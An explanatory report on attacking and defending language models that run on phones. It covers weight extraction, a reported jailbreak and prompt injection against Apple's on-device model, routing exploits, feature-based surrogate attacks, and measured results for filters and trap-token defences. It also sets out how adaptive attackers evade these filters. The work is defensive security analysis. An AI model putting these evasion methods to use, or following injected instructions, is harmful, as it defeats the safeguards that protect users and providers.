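A firm that puts a language model on phones should assume that determined attackers can obtain the model's weights and test attacks on them unobserved. Some of the most effective filters in published tests need more memory than a phone can spare, and researchers have rarely tested defences against attackers who know about them. Server providers are better placed, because an attack computed on a phone has to reach the server before it can do harm there.

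### How well phones protect the weights

Developers can encrypt a model file so that someone who copies it off a phone cannot read it. *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc* (Pastuszak, 2026) describes how Apple's tools do this for models that developers add to their apps, using the AES-128 cipher and FairPlay, Apple's copy-protection system. But a phone has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so a readable copy exists in memory while the app is working.

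In *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2021), Sun, Sun and colleagues measured how well such protection worked. They collected 46,753 popular Android apps from the American and Chinese app markets and found 1,468 that ran machine-learning models on the phone. Of these, 602 (41%) did not protect their models at all. They extracted models from 66% of the apps that did, using fairly simple techniques. The study predates chat models on phones, so the percentages may not apply to the models that Apple and Google ship now.

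A trusted execution environment, a part of the processor whose memory the phone's ordinary software cannot read, gives stronger protection. Huang, Zhang and colleagues, in *THEMIS*, call it a robust solution but point to practical difficulties, including speed. About half of the apps in *Mind Your Weight(s)* used the phone's graphics processor to speed up their models. Ordinary software also needs that processor, so a model moved into the secure area would lose the speedup.

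Wang (2026) describes further drawbacks of running a language model in TrustZone, the secure area on Arm processors. Before the model can start, the system must free a large unbroken block of memory, which takes time, and then read the weights from storage and decrypt them. Larger models have more weights to load and decrypt, so language models are probably among the hardest to protect this way.

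Formats without gradients also offer weak protection, because attackers can convert the model to a format with gradients using a tool like the one Liu, Li and colleagues built. None of these measures helps much when a closely related model is public. Encrypting the next Gemini Nano, for example, would hide little more than its differences from Gemma 4.

The provider can't see attacks on a model that runs offline, even if the model is kept perfectly secret, so it may learn of a weakness only when someone reports it. Fixes also take longer to reach users. A provider can replace a server model for everyone at once, but a phone keeps its old model until an update arrives. An attacker can refuse the update, or keep a copy of the old weights to use as a surrogate.

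### A flaw in Apple's on-device model

*Is That a Bad Apple in Your Pocket?*, by researchers at the organisation behind the RSAC security conference, describes an attack on the language model in Apple's operating systems. As far as the researchers could determine, neither users nor apps can read the model's weights. Apps can reach the model only through an interface that the operating system controls, and the researchers believe that Apple filters all inputs and outputs.

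The attack got past the filters and the model's refusals in 76% of tests on 100 random prompts. RSAC reported it to Apple on 15 October 2025, and Apple added protections in iOS 26.4 and macOS 26.4. The researchers had seen no sign that anyone had exploited the flaw. According to heise online's *Prompt Injection Attacks on Apple Intelligence*, two papers at the conference described attacks on Apple's system, and Apple has reportedly fixed both flaws.

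The attackers succeeded even though they apparently could not read the model's weights. Protecting the weights may make attacks harder to develop, but this model also needed protection against malicious input text.

The practical harm is less certain than the success rate. In the published example, the model only insults its user. RSAC infers that an attacker could have manipulated any data the app could reach, such as fitness records or family videos, but does not report having done so. It estimates that 100,000 to more than 1 million people were already using vulnerable apps. This estimate is rough because the researchers based it on the number of app reviews, assuming that 0.5% to 5% of customers write one.

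### Attacks by the owner and attacks on the owner

A phone's owner controls everything around the model, so an owner who wants a forbidden answer can turn off a filter or load the same weights in an app that has none. Protection on the device may deter casual users but cannot stop a determined owner. The harm also depends on how useful the answers are and whether the owner could have got them from another downloadable model with weaker refusals.

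A filter on the device is more likely to help against indirect prompt injection than against an owner who wants to get around it. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker is a stranger, and the owner has good reason to leave the filter on. The stranger can practise on an identical phone but cannot change the software on the owner's.

Published tests of defences for small models mostly measure how often a model answers harmful questions. They don't show whether a defence stops hidden instructions that need not look harmful, such as one to forward an email or recommend a bakery. Wang and colleagues warn that phone assistants often have access to tools and system functions, so a successful attack could compromise the device. They suggest scanning local documents for malicious instructions, but do not test how well this works. An app can also limit the damage without detecting the attack, for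 example by asking the owner to confirm before the assistant sends or deletes anything.

### When the phone passes requests to a server

According to SecurityWeek, Apple's on-device model handles most tasks itself and passes complex ones to larger models on Apple's servers. This is called routing, and it means that each request faces only the refusals of the model that answers it. The attacks that heise online reports relied partly on the weaker local model receiving requests first.

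Suppose a cooking assistant must refuse dessert questions, but its phone model wrongly answers 30% of them and its server model 2%. If the router keeps 60% of these questions on the phone and sends the rest to the server, the assistant answers 0.6 × 30% + 0.4 × 2% = 18.8% of them. An attacker who learns to make every question look simple can keep them all on the phone and get answers to 30%. Improving the server model's refusals would not lower that rate.

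Routing matters less when the attacker owns the phone, since going offline would force the local model to answer anyway. It matters more for hidden instructions, because summarising an email is the kind of task a phone would do locally. A hidden instruction could also reach the server if the phone's model sends its summary there with a harder request, since the summary may still contain the attacker's text. The server should therefore treat text from the phone's model as no more trustworthy than the email itself.

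### Splitting one model between device and server

In split inference, the device runs a model's first layers and sends their output, called intermediate features, to a server, which runs the rest. This reduces computation on the device, but the features reveal more about the model than its final answers do.

*Exploiting Edge Features for Transferable Adversarial Attacks in Distributed Machine Learning* (2025) tests whether an eavesdropper can use them. The attacker has access to neither half of the model but can query it and intercept the features in transit, for example on a badly configured network. An attacker without the features would train a surrogate to give the same outputs as the target. With them, the attacker can also train the surrogate to process inputs in a similar way:

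surrogate's loss = difference in outputs + difference in intermediate features

This raised the success rate against an image classifier from 69% to 96% for an attack that queries the target, and from 61% to 96% for one that computes the altered image entirely on the surrogate. The surrogate in the first test had a different design from the target, so the attacker did not need to know how the target was built.

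Encrypting the connection would stop an eavesdropper but not the device's owner, who has the first layers and can compute the features for any input. The experiments cover only image classifiers. In a split language model, the device would send activations for the tokens in a prompt. Angell and colleagues found that jailbreaks transfer well between models with similar representations, which gives some reason to expect the same problem there.

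### Filters larger than the model they protect

Yi and colleagues tested two defences on four small models. Llama-Guard-3-8B, a language model Meta trained to recognise unsafe text, blocked prompts it judged unsafe. SmoothLLM makes several copies of each prompt, changes some characters at random in each, and combines the model's replies. A suffix that depends on exact tokens tends to stop working when a few characters change. DeepInception, the second attack in the table, hides the request in nested fictional scenes. The numbers in the table are attack success rates.

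| Model | GCG, no defence | GCG, Llama-Guard-3 | GCG, SmoothLLM | DeepInception, no defence | DeepInception, Llama-Guard-3 | DeepInception, SmoothLLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 72% | 0% | 20% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 20% | 0% | 2% | 30% | 2% | 6% |
| MiniCPM 1B | 38% | 0% | 12% | 64% | 2% | 2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 80% | 0% | 2% | 76% | 2% | 10% |

Both defences look excellent, but neither suits a phone. The guard has 8 billion parameters, more than twice as many as the largest Qwen model in the table and seven times as many as TinyLlama. Even at 4 bits per weight, it would take up 4 gigabytes. SmoothLLM needs no second model, but it has to run the protected model once for every copy of the prompt.

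The guard's results are also biased, because Yi and colleagues used the same guard to judge whether attacks had succeeded. If it misses some kind of harmful content in a prompt, it may also miss it in the reply, and the attack then counts as a failure. The table also leaves out harmless prompts, so a filter that blocked far too much could score just as well.

Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TrapSuffix*, found both defences much less effective. They tested the defences against five suffix attacks on models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, using GPT-4o as the judge. Without a defence, the attacks succeeded 53% of the time on average. A version of Llama Guard that checked prompts reduced this to 26%, and SmoothLLM reduced it to 23%. Llama Guard still let through GCG attacks on 25% of requests to Vicuna 13B. It is unclear why the results of the two studies differ, since they used different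 models and judges, and perhaps different versions of Llama Guard.

Du and colleagues also measured the time and memory that defences add. Llama Guard added 0.4 seconds and about 15 gigabytes of memory, and SmoothLLM added 39 seconds. They ran their experiments on data-centre graphics processors, and a phone would probably take longer.

### Five lighter defences

Wang and colleagues tested four defences, chosen to be light enough to run on small devices, on all 59 of their small models. One blocks prompts that contain a stretch of very improbable text, and another is a 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3. Retokenization splits the prompt into different tokens from the usual ones to break up an adversarial suffix. Self-Reminder adds an instruction to answer responsibly.

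The fifth defence, R2D2, changes the model itself through adversarial training. Wang and colleagues applied it to three of the weaker models, training them on attacks from SimpleAdaptive, which combines a long template with a suffix search. The table also includes PAIR and PAP, attacks in which a second language model rewrites the harmful request in natural language.

| Defence | Where it worked best | Where it failed |
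|---|---|---|
| Improbable-text filter | GCG fell to nearly 0% | PAIR and PAP hardly changed |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | Most attacks fell by about half | SimpleAdaptive fell by only 2% |
| Retokenization | Most attacks fell to about 20% | StableLM models stayed at 20% to 60% |
| Self-Reminder | Success fell by up to 16% across all models | MobileLLaMA models became slightly easier to attack |
| R2D2 | Average success fell from 58% to about 10% | Crescendo hardly changed |

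Retokenization works partly by confusing the model. MobiLlama misread "identity theft" as "identify the ft" and gave a harmless but irrelevant answer. The same confusion could spoil its answer to a user asking how to prevent identity theft. Self-Reminder helped mainly on models that already had fairly good refusals, such as the Qwen and Gemma families, and helped least on those with the weakest refusals.

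R2D2 reduced SimpleAdaptive's success to zero and nearly eliminated several attacks that use similar templates or suffixes. PAIR and PAP still succeeded about a fifth of the time. Crescendo, which builds up to the harmful request over several conversation turns, was as effective as before. The other four defences examine one prompt at a time, so Wang and colleagues did not test them against Crescendo. These defences are probably weak against gradual attacks, but this has not been measured.

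Neither study's main tests include an attacker who knows about a filter and adjusts the attack to pass it. This matters especially on a phone, where the attacker can inspect the filter as well as the model. If the filter blocks improbable text, the attacker can discard suffixes that would trigger it and keep searching, or write the request in ordinary language. The measured success rates therefore apply to attacks that were not designed to evade the filters, and an attacker who adapts would probably succeed more often.

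### A filter small enough for a phone

In *LiteLMGuard*, Nakka, Mondal and colleagues (2025) built a filter with 15 million parameters, less than 1% of the size of any language model they tested it with. The filter classifies each prompt as suitable to answer or not before it reaches the language model. They made it by fine-tuning ELECTRA, an existing text model, on 2,440 prompts collected from GPT-4o, split evenly between the two classes.

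The filter took about 135 milliseconds per prompt on average when installed on three Android phones, though a few prompts took nearly half a second on one phone. The next table compares the share of harmful prompts it caught with the shares caught by two much larger filters that run on servers. Each cell gives results for two collections of harmful requests, one of 50 and one of 120.

| Filter | Plain requests | DeepInception | AutoDAN |
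|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLMGuard | 88.0% and 96.7% | 100% and 100% | 94.0% and 84.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 100% and 95.8% | 96.0% and 86.7% | 68.0% and 76.7% |
| ShieldGemma | 96.0% and 85.0% | 100% and 100% | 98.0% and 100% |

These are impressive results for such a small filter. On Microsoft's Phi-2, it cut the rate of unsafe answers to plain requests in the smaller collection from 86% to 12%. But the headline accuracy of 94% is an average over harmful prompts only, so a filter that blocked every prompt would score 100%.

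The best evidence of how the filter handles harmless prompts comes from its own collection, where it misclassified 1.6% of one class and 2.9% of the other. Suppose the error rate for harmless prompts lies in this range and one prompt in 100 is harmful. Out of 1,000 prompts, the filter would block about 9 of the 10 harmful ones and 16 to 29 harmless ones, so at least three in five blocked prompts would be harmless. The error rate could be higher in practice if real users' questions are harder to classify than the examples GPT-4o wrote.

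Nakka and colleagues did not test LiteLMGuard against an attacker who knew about it, and they recommend adversarial training to prepare it for more sophisticated attackers. They had not trained it on jailbreaks, so its results against DeepInception and AutoDAN are encouraging, but both attacks were designed to fool language models, not this filter. An attacker who targeted the filter would need very little compute to search for prompts that get past it, since it is a classifier with only 15 million parameters. The device's owner would not need to search, because the filter is part of the chat app and the language model can run without it.

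### Setting traps for a suffix search

Du and colleagues try to make the search for a suffix fail, instead of recognising the suffix afterwards. They train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves while its original weights stay the same. The training uses a secret list of trap tokens that seldom occur in ordinary text, and pursues four aims:

- A suffix with a trap token should have a lower loss for the attacker than a similar suffix without one, so that the search prefers it.
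- That loss should still be too high for the suffix to produce a harmful answer.
- The gradient should rank trap tokens above other replacements.
- A prompt with a trap token should get a harmless reply that contains no refusal, so that an attacker who only looks for refusals stops too early.

It is as if the maker of the café's spam filter had arranged for one useless word to look like the best choice at every step. The search either gets stuck or finds a working suffix that contains trap tokens, which a simple check can detect:

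traceability score = number of trap tokens in the prompt / number of tokens in the prompt

The check takes about 0.2 milliseconds and the adapter adds 16 megabytes, so a phone could run both. Across five attacks on three models, the average success rate fell from 53% to about 1%. The abstract gives "below 0.01%", which is apparently the fraction 0.01 from the detailed results mislabeled as a percentage.

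Even the 1% depends on an unusual way of counting, because Du and colleagues treat an attack as a failure if the suffix contains a trap token, even when the model gives a harmful answer. Their results list 124 harmful answers, 109 of them traceable, in what appear to be 1,500 attempts, a rate of about 8%. The Transfer attack, which aims to produce suffixes that work on many models, drew harmful answers in 91 of 300 attempts, or 30%, compared with 69% without the defence.

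Counting traceable attacks as failures makes sense if software blocks the prompt or reports it. That could work against a stranger's injected text, but not against a phone's owner, who can skip the check and read the answer. The check could also flag ordinary prompts. Du and colleagues propose setting the threshold so that about 80% of ordinary prompts fall at or below it, and they used a threshold of zero. If they chose it that way, up to a fifth of ordinary prompts could contain a trap token.

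Unlike the other studies, this one tests attackers who know about the defence. Du and colleagues gave the attacker between 20% and 100% of the trap list, and the attacker avoided those tokens. GCG still never succeeded on Qwen2.5 7B, even when the attacker had the full list and searched for up to 4,000 steps.

However, the test with the trap list used only 25 requests, and in another experiment of the same size, GCG succeeded on only 16% of requests even without a defence. If the attacker's true success rate were 10%, 25 attempts would still have a 7% chance of producing no successes. The test also used only GCG, so it does not show how well the defence holds up when an informed attacker changes method. Du and colleagues acknowledge that natural-language attacks are outside its scope.

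The adapter did stop one kind of transfer. Suffixes from the Transfer attack on an original model never worked on the same model with the adapter. This could help a phone maker whose model descends from an open one, because suffixes that attackers developed on the public version would fail on the phone. It would help less once attackers had extracted the phone's own version. All the models tested had at least 7 billion parameters, so the defence also needs testing on models that fit on phones. The adapter had little effect on most measures of general ability, but Vicuna's score on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 54.6% to 50.4%.

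### What a server provider can do

A server provider can check prompts and replies with filters too large for a phone. In Du and colleagues' tests, a guard model called WildGuard used 29 gigabytes of memory and added a delay of about 2.3 seconds. When it checked prompts, no attack succeeded more than 4% of the time on any of the three models. A data centre can supply that much memory, though users might notice the delay.

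A filter for improbable text takes less time but is less dependable against transferred attacks. It reduced GCG's success on Vicuna from 71% to 9%, but it reduced the Transfer attack's success only from 89% to 83% on Qwen and from 38% to 31% on Llama 3 8B, so a provider cannot assume that every suffix from a small model will look like gibberish.

Checking replies as well as prompts gives the provider a second chance to stop an attack. If the prompt classifier misses 10% of attacks and the reply classifier misses 10% of harmful replies, only 1% get past both, as long as their mistakes are unrelated. If both miss the same attacks, 10% still get through. The attack on Apple's phone model got past both the input and output filters, so a provider should measure the combined miss rate. It should also avoid shipping the server's classifiers on phones, where attackers could test attacks on them.

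Monitoring can catch attackers whose individual prompts look harmless. Zou and colleagues' suffixes worked on many different requests, which gives attackers a reason to reuse them. The same odd string from several accounts is therefore a useful warning, and so is a run of blocked requests from one account. These signals work best when transfer rates are low and the attacker fails often.

A provider could also put traps in the small model it ships and look for the trap tokens in prompts to its server. Du and colleagues' results offer limited support for this. Suffixes computed on Qwen and Vicuna models with the trap adapter still carried traces of the traps when used against other companies' models, but suffixes from the adapted Llama model did not. The traps also did not reliably stop attacks from transferring. Suffixes from Qwen succeeded on three closed models 10.3% of the time on average,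 with or without the adapter. An attacker who knew the whole trap list could avoid leaving traces, so the method would mostly catch attackers who did not know about it.

Unlike outsiders, the provider has access to both models before either is public. It can compute attacks on the phone model, and on an unrelated open model for comparison, and then try them on the server model. It can run them first without filters, to measure how well they transfer, and then with all defences in place, to see what an attacker would achieve. The test should include injected instructions as well as harmful questions, and the provider should repeat it whenever it changes either model.

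A transfer rate that looks negligible in a small test can still be useful to an attacker who can make many attempts. If none of 300 independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate could still be about 1%. At that rate, 10,000 attempts would be expected to produce about 100 successes, unless the provider closed the attacker's accounts first.

If the test finds a problem, the provider can strengthen the server model before releasing the phone model, or retrain the phone model so that its gradients are less similar to the server model's. Training the server model on the successful attacks may also help, but the R2D2 results suggest that this would protect it mainly against similar attacks. Acting before release matters because the provider cannot recall phone weights that attackers have already copied, although it can keep changing the server model.
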